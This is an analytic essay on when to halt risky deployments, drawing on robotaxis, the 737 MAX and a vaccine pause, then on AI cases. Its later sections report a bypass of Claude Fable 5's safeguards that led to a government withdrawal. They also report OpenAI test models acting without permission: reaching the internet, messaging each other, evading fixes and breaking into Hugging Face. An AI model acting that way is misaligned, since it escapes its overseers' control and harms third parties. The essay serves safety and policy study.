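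In these figures, a crash that causes a bruise and one that causes a death each count as one injury crash, so a fault that mostly kills people deserves a lower threshold than the table gives. The figures also leave out convenience. The service provides about 50 rides a minute (Oh, *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). If a halt delayed each of half a million riders by ten minutes, they would lose about 83,000 hours a week in total. That loss matters, even if nobody would weigh it equally against an injury.

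The strongest argument for a narrower halt is that it reduces *b* far more than it reduces the protection. Suppose a defect would make the whole fleet ten times as dangerous, but all the additional crashes would occur on one kind of road, which accounts for 5% of the miles. Halting the whole fleet would be justified only if the chance of the defect were at least 51%. Closing only that kind of road would prevent the same crashes and reduce *b* to a twentieth, so the required chance falls to under 3%. California's decision to close only the freeways to Waymo follows this logic, although nobody has published the injury rates needed to calculate the required chance in that case.

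Officials can also narrow a halt by adding human supervision instead of restricting it by location. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) models a project that can switch between leaving all decisions to an AI system and having a person assist it. Full delegation is cheaper, but one incident can set off others, and the best time to switch depends on how many incidents have accumulated. Before anyone could use the model, they would need good measurements of how much human supervision helps. It may not help much, as the case of Uber's inattentive operator in Tempe suggests.

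### The 737 MAX, which kept flying

Officials seldom have numbers for *p*, *b* and *d* when they decide, but in two cases outside AI they had some of them.

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed after a faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down. On 7 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a directive reminding pilots how to respond, according to FlightGlobal. In December, FAA engineers estimated that if Boeing never repaired the software, there would be 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

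The FAA expected a repair by July 2019 and let the aircraft fly in the meantime. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reported that the two crashes killed 346 people.

There was hardly any doubt about *p*. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* shows that by the time of the forecast, the FAA knew MCAS had been a main cause of the crash and had decided to require a design change. The harm from flying with the defect until the repair arrived, *d*, was still uncertain.

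The committee translated the forecast into one fatal crash every two years, which overstates the risk of the decision to keep flying. The FAA had assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years, and airlines had only 387 by March 2019. If the risk is proportional to the number of aircraft, that smaller fleet would have a crash about every 24 years. The chance of one in the seven months before the expected repair would be about 2.4%. At roughly 190 deaths per crash, that is four to five expected deaths.

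Grounding nearly 400 new 737 MAX jets for seven months would have cost airlines a great deal and forced them to cancel many flights. Many of the passengers could have flown on older aircraft, so a grounding would probably have caused few deaths, if any. Based on the FAA's figures, someone who considered only lives would have grounded the jets, but might have decided otherwise after considering the money too.

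The bigger problem was that one input was little better than a guess. The engineers had assumed that only one flight crew in 100 would fail to respond properly. The Columbian quotes Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, on how he once chose a similar figure for a different analysis. He asked several FAA pilots, got wildly different answers, and settled on one in 100 as a reasonable estimate.

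Better evidence had existed since 2012, when one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to the same kind of failure in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Boeing told the House committee that it could find no record of sharing the test result with the FAA. The Lion Air crash also counted against the assumption, though less than it might seem to, because that crew had not known MCAS existed and the November directive was meant to prepare later crews.

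The forecast number of crashes is proportional to the share of crews that fail. Suppose the FAA had put a 75% chance on one crew in 100 failing and a 25% chance on one in four. Crashes would be 25 times as frequent in the second case, so the average forecast would be seven times as high (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 25). Expected deaths before the repair would rise from between four and five to more than 30. About 90% of those deaths come from the less likely case, which an analysis based only on the best guess leaves out.

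The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found this weakness in the FAA's method generally. It recommended that the agency write down how its staff should account for uncertainty when deciding whether aircraft are safe to keep flying. The FAA refused to discuss the MAX forecast with the Academies' committee.

Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended relying on crews, telling House investigators that "pilots are part of the system", which is true of every airliner. But in February 2019 he and his colleagues had described the Lion Air crash to members of Congress as a "one-off", a poor description because every MAX carried the same faulty software.

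The FAA also had narrower options than grounding. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the jets between the two crashes, increasing the fleet by more than half. Stopping deliveries until the repair was ready would have kept more jets with the fault from entering service, without cancelling flights on those already flying.

The second crash came about three months after the forecast. The chance of a crash in that time was about 1% on the FAA's assumption, and about 23% if one crew in four failed. The crash was therefore strong evidence that the forecast was far too low, and regulators were right to ground the aircraft without waiting for a third.

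### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine, which officials paused

On 13 April 2021, US health agencies recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine. *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) cites six cases of a rare and severe blood clot in the brain, combined with low blood platelet levels, as the reason. Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses by then. The agencies lifted the pause ten days later.

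Six cases in 6.8 million doses is about 0.9 per million, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 1.9. Unlike Uber's single death, six cases were enough to estimate the reported rate fairly closely. The agencies were mostly uncertain about how many cases doctors had missed and how many recently vaccinated people might still develop clots.

Whether the pause saved lives depends mainly on how many people promptly got a different vaccine. Suppose that ten days without any vaccine would cause ten Covid deaths per million people kept waiting, a made-up figure, and count each clot as a death. At the reported clot rate, the pause saves lives only if more than 91% of those people promptly get a different vaccine. If the true clot rate was ten times the reported one, more than 12% would be enough. Two other vaccines were in wide use in the United States by then, so the pause did much less harm than it would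 have in a country that relied on this one.

The pause was also a quick way to warn doctors, who often treat clots with heparin, that heparin can make this particular kind worse. The death counts don't reflect this benefit. A warning letter would have been less disruptive, but doctors might not have read it.

All six patients were women under 50, so the agencies could have paused the vaccine only for that group. If men and women had received equal numbers of doses and faced equal risks, there would have been a one in 64 chance that all six patients were women. That is fairly good evidence of a difference in risk, but it would have been weak grounds for telling men that the vaccine was safe for them. Pausing the vaccine for everyone for ten days was a reasonable way to find out more.

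Critics of such pauses worry most about public confidence, because a loss of trust can last much longer than the halt. The evidence is mixed. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* used two large online surveys of American adults and concluded that the vaccine pause was unlikely to be a major barrier to vaccination. Two-thirds of respondents had heard of the pause. Hesitancy among the unvaccinated was already rising before it, continued to rise during it, and levelled off afterwards. You would not expect this pattern if the pause had done great and lasting damage, though nobody knows how hesitancy would have changed without it.

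*Stemming the tide of distrust* classed 23% of its unvaccinated respondents as strongly influenced by the Johnson & Johnson pause, and this group was much more distrustful of the effectiveness of Covid-19 vaccines. The pause may have caused that distrust, or people who already distrusted vaccines may have seen the pause as confirmation. The online surveys fit the second explanation slightly better, because people who said the pause had put them off were less inclined towards every vaccine, not only Johnson & Johnson's.

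Mishra and Dexter (2024), in *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, tried to get round this problem with counterfactual questions, which ask people how they would have felt otherwise, but people may not know. The same survey found gaps in the public's understanding of the official messages, so some of the lost confidence may have come from how the agencies explained the pause.

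Comparing countries avoids relying on people's accounts of their own motives. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* compared changes in vaccination between countries that paused the vaccine in March 2021 and countries that didn't, and found no significant difference. It advised regulators not to depart from their usual safety procedures just to protect public confidence. But the comparison could miss some of the harm to confidence, because news crosses borders. If Belgians read that Germany had paused the vaccine, confidence might fall in both countries, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the shared loss. In fact, use of the AstraZeneca vaccine fell behind in all the countries studied.

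Officials should therefore add something to *b* for lost confidence, but the evidence doesn't justify adding much for a short, well-explained pause. They should also allow for the confidence they would lose if people later learned they had known about the clots and carried on.

### Getting more from one event

The FAA and the health agencies had to act on very few events. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways an organisation can learn more from so few. It can study the event in much more detail, asking people with different jobs and interests what they noticed and how they interpret it. It can also imagine events that nearly happened or could have happened, and treat these as additional experience.

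In the Tempe investigation, the NTSB traced the software's decisions through the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, and Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash. These simulations are weaker evidence than 20 real crashes because they all depend on the same assumptions about the sensors and brakes. But they can show whether a crash needed an unlikely combination of circumstances or would have happened in almost any circumstances.

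Near misses are hard to learn from. When a pilot narrowly avoids a collision, the airline can conclude either that its flights are dangerous or that its pilots are good at avoiding collisions. Waymo's entries into closures are similarly ambiguous, since a worker who was not hit may have been lucky or may never have been in danger.

March and colleagues also point out that an organisation needs both to interpret an event correctly and to agree on the interpretation, and that these aims can conflict. After the Lion Air crash, FAA and Boeing officials largely agreed that well-briefed pilots could handle an MCAS failure. Their agreement made it easier to act quickly, but left few people in either organisation with a reason to test the assumption.

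### What a halt prevents people from learning

Stopping after a bad result also cuts off the evidence that might have shown the result to be misleading. Denrell and March call this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one.

Too much pessimism about a robot doesn't correct itself the way too much optimism does, because a city that stops using the robot gets no more experience with it. Suppose 1,000 cities each try a robot that is better than the alternative in 60% of months, and each city drops it for good if the first month goes badly. About 400 cities will drop it and go on believing it's worse, while the other 600 will keep using it and eventually learn how good it is. If the robot is instead better in only 40% of months, about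 400 cities will have a good first month and keep it, but they will learn from later months that they were wrong.

The result doesn't depend on any city in this example being timid or irrational, or stopping completely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends it to learners who merely use an option less after a bad experience and so correct their mistakes about it more slowly.

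This is a good reason to allow some limited use during a halt, but not a reason to avoid halting. People can learn about a dangerous fault without exposing anyone to it, and the California DMV let both Cruise and Waymo keep testing with a person in the driver's seat.

The effect does the most damage when a withdrawal is permanent. New York withdrew its subway robot after one pilot, and the police probably still believe what they believed about it in early 2024. Scheduling another trial for a year or two later would have let them find out whether newer robots were any better.

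### Drawing the line in advance

Organisations can also decide in advance what will make them stop a deployment. Suppose a sound system averages one incident of a certain kind a month and a defective one averages five. At the start of each month, there is a 5% chance that the system is defective. The Poisson distribution then gives the consequences of stopping at different numbers of incidents.

| Stop at this many incidents in a month | Chance of a defect after exactly that many | Sound system halted in a given month | Sound system halted at least once in a year | Defective system caught in its first month |
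|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 26% | 97% | 96% |
| 3 | 11% | 8% | 63% | 88% |
| 4 | 38% | 2% | 21% | 73% |
| 5 | 75% | 0.4% | 4% | 56% |

The decision rule gives the best number of incidents at which to stop. If *d* is nine times *b*, the bar is 10%, so the operator should stop at three incidents. A sound system would then be halted needlessly in nearly two years out of three, which is justified when the defect is so much worse than the halt. If the bar were 51%, as it is for the whole robotaxi fleet with a tenfold defect, the operator should wait for five incidents.

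*RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors that interrupt a robot when it seems about to fail, offers a simpler check. It divides the loss avoided by stopping real failures early by the extra loss from a false alarm, which gives a break-even false-alarm rate. If each halt lasts a month, the break-even rate for stopping at three incidents is about 41%. The actual rate is 8%, so the rule is much better than never stopping. Stopping at two incidents also passes, although it is a worse rule than stopping at three, so an operator can use the check to reject bad rules but not to choose the best one.

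Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder for anyone to move it later. A company with a fleet on the road has an interest in deciding that three incidents are too few to act on, while an official who has just watched a viral video may decide that one is enough. A fixed rule counts an incident the same whether or not someone filmed it. The rule has to define an incident carefully, because a company that does its own counting can stay below the threshold by classifying incidents leniently.

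The threshold also needs a suitable action attached to it. Before the Lion Air crash, the FAA already had a rule that it must issue at least a directive if the forecast risk for a fleet exceeded 0.02. The forecast for the MAX was 15.4, which is 770 times that threshold. The FAA did issue a directive, and the rule required nothing more. If a second, higher threshold had required grounding the fleet unless a named official objected in writing, somebody would have had to defend the assumption about pilots.

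Rules like these work worst when a system fails in a way that nobody had thought to count. A limit on injury crashes would not have stopped Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, or Waymo after its cars drove into road closures.

A single surprising failure can still justify a halt. Suppose engineers had expected a sound system to have a certain failure at most once in ten years, and a defective system to have it about once a month. One occurrence in a month is then about 44 times as likely if the system is defective, and the chance of a defect rises from 5% to 70%. That is above every bar in the robotaxi table that allows a halt. For failures that should almost never happen, the threshold for a halt should be one occurrence.

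That calculation needs someone to have listed beforehand what should almost never happen, and no list can cover everything. An operator could add a general rule that if its engineers can't explain a failure within, say, two days, they halt the affected feature until they can. This rule would sometimes stop a sound system over a harmless oddity. It would also depend on judgement, because a company under pressure can usually find some explanation in two days. Whoever decides whether the explanation is good enough should therefore not be responsible for keeping the system running.

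## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, withdrawn by government order in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government for the first time forced a company to withdraw a frontier model. It had not said beforehand what kind of failure would lead it to do so. The Commerce Department acted after a report of one bypass in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It has not published its evidence, so anyone judging the order has to rely on leaked letters, unnamed officials and statements from Anthropic, which wanted its models back on sale.

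### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that blocked help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to approved members of Project Glasswing, who use Anthropic's models to find and repair software flaws before attackers can exploit them.

According to Anthropic, the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, who had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a White House call about something else, and officials sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. They add that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models.

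The next day officials told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. A letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by 10 p.m. Lutnick let Mythos 5 return for a list of approved organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 had been unavailable for six times as long as it was first available when it returned on 1 July.

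### How a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

Bloomberg News' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's demand that Anthropic get an "individually-validated license" before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as exporting it (a *deemed export*). Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a Canadian engineer at a bank in Ohio still counted as foreign. The letter did not order a shutdown, but it threatened criminal penalties, and Anthropic couldn't check nationalities quickly, so it shut everyone out.

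Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence. According to Just Security, the department sends these fairly regularly to stop sales of chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but had never sent one this broad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds: a 2018 law on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

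Neither ground fits very well. Customers use Fable 5 over the internet and never receive a copy. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it did not already have that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to cancel the order, arguing that it went beyond the law.

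### Four premises of a recall

The government never set out its full argument, but a case for the recall needs four premises:

1. Someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.
2. The bypass unlocked a dangerous ability.
3. Attackers could not get the same ability from other models.
4. Withdrawing both models was in proportion to the danger.

Few people deny that Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had read their report, does deny it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, where she calls the behaviour ordinary defensive work. But by her own account, Fable 5 at first refused the researchers' request, so the safeguards did cover that request and the researchers did get past them.

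A bypass of Anthropic's safeguards can be harmless, because its *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, deliberately block many requests that are probably innocent, as a safety margin. A narrow bypass may let through only requests within that margin, while a *universal jailbreak* would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic said that testers, including the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

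U.S. officials and Anthropic give contradictory accounts of what the bypass unlocked. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports the officials' claim that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic said on 12 June that the technique had found a few minor, already known flaws. On 30 June it added that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them.

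Moussouris's description is close to Anthropic's. She is well qualified to judge and sits on one of the Commerce Department's own technical advisory committees, but she got the report from Anthropic and believed she was the only outsider who had read it. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that more than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter against the order. The number later passed 100. Since Moussouris wrote that her colleagues hadn't yet read the report, their signatures are good evidence that defenders wanted the models back but hardly any evidence about what the bypass could do.

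Anthropic's best evidence concerns the third premise. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and that eight models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, reproduced the code for exploiting one of them. Anthropic had an interest in these results, but officials and Amazon also had the report and could have exposed any false results by repeating the tests. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also concluded that the abilities in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge.

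This still doesn't show that the bypass was harmless. Two models can both find an easy flaw even if one is far more capable. Researchers test models on known flaws so that they can check the answers, so it is not very reassuring that these flaws were known and easy. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws better than any other model and nearly any human. The open letter defending Anthropic, quoted in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, contradicts this claim by calling such models "not uniquely good" compared with other frontier models.

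Amazon's results, as Anthropic and Moussouris describe them, don't settle the key question of whether the bypass would also have worked on harder tasks.

### Was the order in proportion?

The rule for halting a robotaxi fleet also works here, if *d* counts only the harm attackers could do beyond what they can already do with other models. Suppose a bypass that opened Fable 5's full abilities would cause 20 times as much harm each week as people lose by going without the models. A halt is then worthwhile if the chance of such a bypass is above about 5% (1 ÷ 21). Officials who put the chance at 10% on Friday evening would have been right to stop Fable 5.

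They then learn that weaker models can do everything in Amazon's report. If a full bypass would have produced something more impressive half the time, the chance of a full bypass falls only to about 5%, right at the bar. If Amazon's researchers had pushed hard enough that a full bypass would have produced such a result nine times in ten, the chance falls to about 1% and the halt should end. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much depended on how hard the researchers had tried. Government testers could probably have found out within days whether the bypass was full by trying it on harder tasks.

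A halt of a few days for Fable 5 would have been defensible even on weak evidence. The actual order is much harder to defend because it had no end date and also covered Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to withdraw it. The government could instead have required Anthropic to send every security-related request to an older model, as Fable 5 already did with many of them, and left the rest of the service running.

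The order also hurt people repairing software. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes the open letter's complaint that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Attackers lost Fable 5 too, but they could still use Kimi K2.7, which the order did not cover.

Anthropic warned that the same standard would stop every new frontier model, but whether it would depends on the standard. If any narrow bypass is enough for a recall, Anthropic is right, because experts know of no model that resists them all. If a government recalled only models that are unusually dangerous without their safeguards, most models would be spared for now. Without a published standard, developers can't tell which one they face. According to Herrera and Nolan, press accounts said that officials were demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass. No company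 could have met that condition, and the government eventually settled for much less.

### Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the administration

Some people doubt that the bypass was the real reason for the order. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In response, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which no American company had been called before. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were continuing this feud and were not seriously frightened by Fable 5. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some AI models may need export limits, also publicly wondered whether national security was the motive.

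There is decent evidence that other concerns also contributed to the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 trusted organisations for an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the added organisations, a South Korean telecoms company, of links to China. The firm that other news accounts named as the likely one denied such links. *A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026) also lists unauthorised Chinese access among the reported causes.

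That worry would explain why the order covered Mythos 5 and why the letter cited foreign military intelligence, neither of which the bypass can explain. It also suggests that Amazon's report triggered a restriction that part of the government already wanted. If so, a different finding a week later might have had the same result.

Officials also blamed Anthropic's response. One told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to the controls, and a source said it had dismissed the first calls. A source close to Anthropic replied that it was in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, received no details and never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagreed about whether chief executive Dario Amodei had been at a wellness retreat. When the California DMV blamed Cruise's conduct in 2023, it published what it said Cruise had left out. The Commerce Department has published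 nothing comparable, so outsiders can't check the accusation.

The treatment of OpenAI is probably the best test of the feud theory. Two weeks after the order, officials asked OpenAI to limit its new model as well, although Sam Altman, its chief executive, had just sat beside the president at an international summit. Dislike of Anthropic can't explain that request, though it may explain why Anthropic instead got a 90-minute deadline and a threat of prosecution. But Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, so the difference may partly reflect how the two companies answered. Officials probably restricted Anthropic's models mainly because they feared AI-assisted hacking, and the feud probably made the order harsher.

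### No review by other departments

On 17 July S&P Global (2026) reported on a House hearing with Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Kessler said that no other department had reviewed the order and that none had to. When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments can give their views, but an is-informed letter doesn't need their agreement. He also denied that the order was based on a phone call, saying it came from "our evaluation of the risks".

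He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, for that evaluation. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers have since tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic is quoting them fairly, government testers thought highly of the safeguards that had supposedly failed. A person close to the company also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

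A second department might have asked why the order included Mythos 5, or whether the same worry applied to GPT-5.5. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, did ask the Commerce Department whether other models had the same ability, what would end the restriction, and whether the department had followed the consultation process that the 2018 law requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler's answer about is-informed letters doesn't address the consultation process.

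Skipping consultation may be justified in an emergency, since a dangerous bypass can spread online in hours. The California DMV can also act before consulting a robotaxi company, but the company can then get a prompt hearing. Lutnick's letter offered Anthropic only the chance to apply for a licence.

### What Anthropic agreed to

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in his letter of 30 June, Lutnick listed Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed.

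Anthropic separately promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious bypasses, and dedicate staff and computing power to joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it also began drafting a scale for rating bypasses. The draft rates a bypass by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. The criteria are sensible, and the dispute centered on the first, though Anthropic has an interest in a scale that makes its own failure look minor.

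Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and that Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. But in Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same flaws and wrote the same code. If those tests were sound, the classifier did little to keep that information from anyone. It also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Its main value may have been to let both sides point to something they had fixed. If the bypass could have done more than Amazon showed, though, the classifier was worth adding.

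### What is still secret

Reporters have seen Lutnick's letters, but neither the government's evaluation nor Amazon's report is public. The letter of 26 June lists the approved organisations in an annex and refers to protocols "without elaborating", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable because publishing a working bypass would help attackers, but that doesn't justify withholding the standard the department used or its reasons for including Mythos 5.

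On 2 June, ten days before the withdrawal order, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme in which developers show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. The administration finished the details in early August and also kept them secret. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the scheme covers only closed models, meaning those whose developers keep the underlying files private, and doesn't clearly define which models are advanced enough to count. Kimi K2.7 would therefore fall outside it, because anyone can download it.

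Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the documents on 1 September (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The scheme was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know about it.

### GPT-5.6, held back without a failure

On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, which it had planned to open to everyone that day, but released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. OpenAI said officials had asked for the limit after seeing what the model could do. Nobody had reported a bypass, an attack or any other incident involving GPT-5.6. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the administration cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July.

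Altman called the limit "bad news", and RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company's hope that such a process would not become the "long-term default". The wait lasted only 12 days and took nothing away from anyone who already relied on the model. Holding back a model before launch is much less disruptive than withdrawing it afterwards, which is a good argument for testing early. But when a restriction starts without an incident, outsiders have no event to investigate or compare the reaction with.

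The limit was technically voluntary, since OpenAI agreed to it, but it came two weeks after the government had shown what it could do to a company that didn't cooperate. Kessler told the House hearing that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result de facto licensing. That seems fair, although the June executive order expressly says that it creates no licensing requirement.

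### Who can halt a frontier model

No US federal law gives an agency general power to take an unsafe AI model off the market. The Commerce Department used an export law, and a court may find that the law doesn't cover remote access. The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label affects military and contractor use but not public use. Members of Congress have introduced a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center for American Progress calls early attempts to deal with the gap. Even Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a transparent process set by law.

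California can suspend a robotaxi company in a day but has no similar power over a chatbot. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation but can't use the act to make a developer take a model offline.

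The European Union has the clearest power. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a provider that refuses, by up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Law | Can it take a released model off the market? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
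| US export controls | In practice yes, but the legal basis is doubtful | Commerce Department |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No, it is voluntary | Developers, under pressure |
| California's frontier AI act | No, fines only | Courts, at the attorney general's request |
| California's unfair competition law | Possibly, through a court order | Courts |
| EU AI Act | Yes, within the EU | European Commission |

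Private groups are now bringing unfair competition claims. Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, according to Claims Journal's article that month, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The groups want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

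California courts can order a business to stop an unfair practice, but a private plaintiff must show that the practice has cost it money or property. That will be difficult for groups whose main fear is a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The case was three weeks old in early December and had not halted anything. If the plaintiffs won, the halt would cover five companies, and no single incident would have triggered it.

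## OpenAI's training pause in 2026 and the thresholds written in advance

OpenAI halted some of its work in the summer of 2026 without a government order, whereas a federal order had taken Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June. The company stopped some research and training after models it was testing internally broke into Hugging Face in July. In August it restricted work on Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in, because Astra seemed close to a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability that OpenAI had defined in writing beforehand. OpenAI thus responded to both an incident and a test result within three weeks.

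### Warnings from late May

OpenAI had signs of trouble almost two months before it ordered a broad halt. In late May, an internal team noticed models accessing the internet without permission and leaving messages for each other. On 27 June, a security monitor raised an alert about a hacking test. Responders investigated, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 4 July, the models' activity knocked out an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline the next day, repaired it, and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. The models broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

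The leaders who handled the July outage didn't realize how much the models were communicating, although colleagues had seen some of it in May. The fixes closed the routes the models had used, but the models found others within about a day of the restart. Waymo's early freeway fixes had a similar weakness.

In fairness to the on-call staff, they also deal with alerts that come to nothing, and without a count of those, outsiders can't tell how strong a warning the June alert was. But interrupting one internal test for a few days is a minor disruption, so even a small chance of serious trouble would have justified it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response" and calls the incident a "warning shot".

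Most of what is known about May and June comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but only of events between 7 and 13 July.

### What stopped and what continued

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the break-in public on 16 July. The company knew that an AI system had carried out the attack, but not whose system it was. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July. Willison (2026), drawing on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, reports that OpenAI staff asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel some exposed credentials, which Hugging Face had already cancelled because the attacker had used them. OpenAI's broad halts began the same day.

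| What stopped | When it stopped | When it resumed | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models in research clusters, where they could run code or use internet tools | Immediately after the incident | A limited version fairly soon, the rest case by case | Incident |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | After the incident | Two weeks later | Incident |
| Work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | 7 August | Case by case; much of it still paused on 18 August | Threshold |
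| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | By 18 August | 28 August | OpenAI named both |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | By 1 September | Still on hold on 1 September | Not stated |

OpenAI also deactivated the research model that had done most of the damage, according to an update to the statement in which it first admitted its role (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI had never meant to release the model.

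Customer products kept running, as did smaller training runs and other research. The decision about products was less obvious than it may look, because one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. OpenAI defends the decision by saying it had switched off the usual safeguards for the test. When it later recreated the conditions, it found that the ordinary ChatGPT setup could make attempts to break into infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. This is the company's own result, but it fits the known facts. A halt limited to research was reasonable if the danger came from running capable models without their safeguards.

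The halts began a day before OpenAI told the public that its models were responsible. OpenAI announced the two-week training pause only on 18 August, after it had ended. If the company had stopped mainly to impress the public, it would probably have announced the pause sooner, though managers must have known on 20 July that the story would soon come out.

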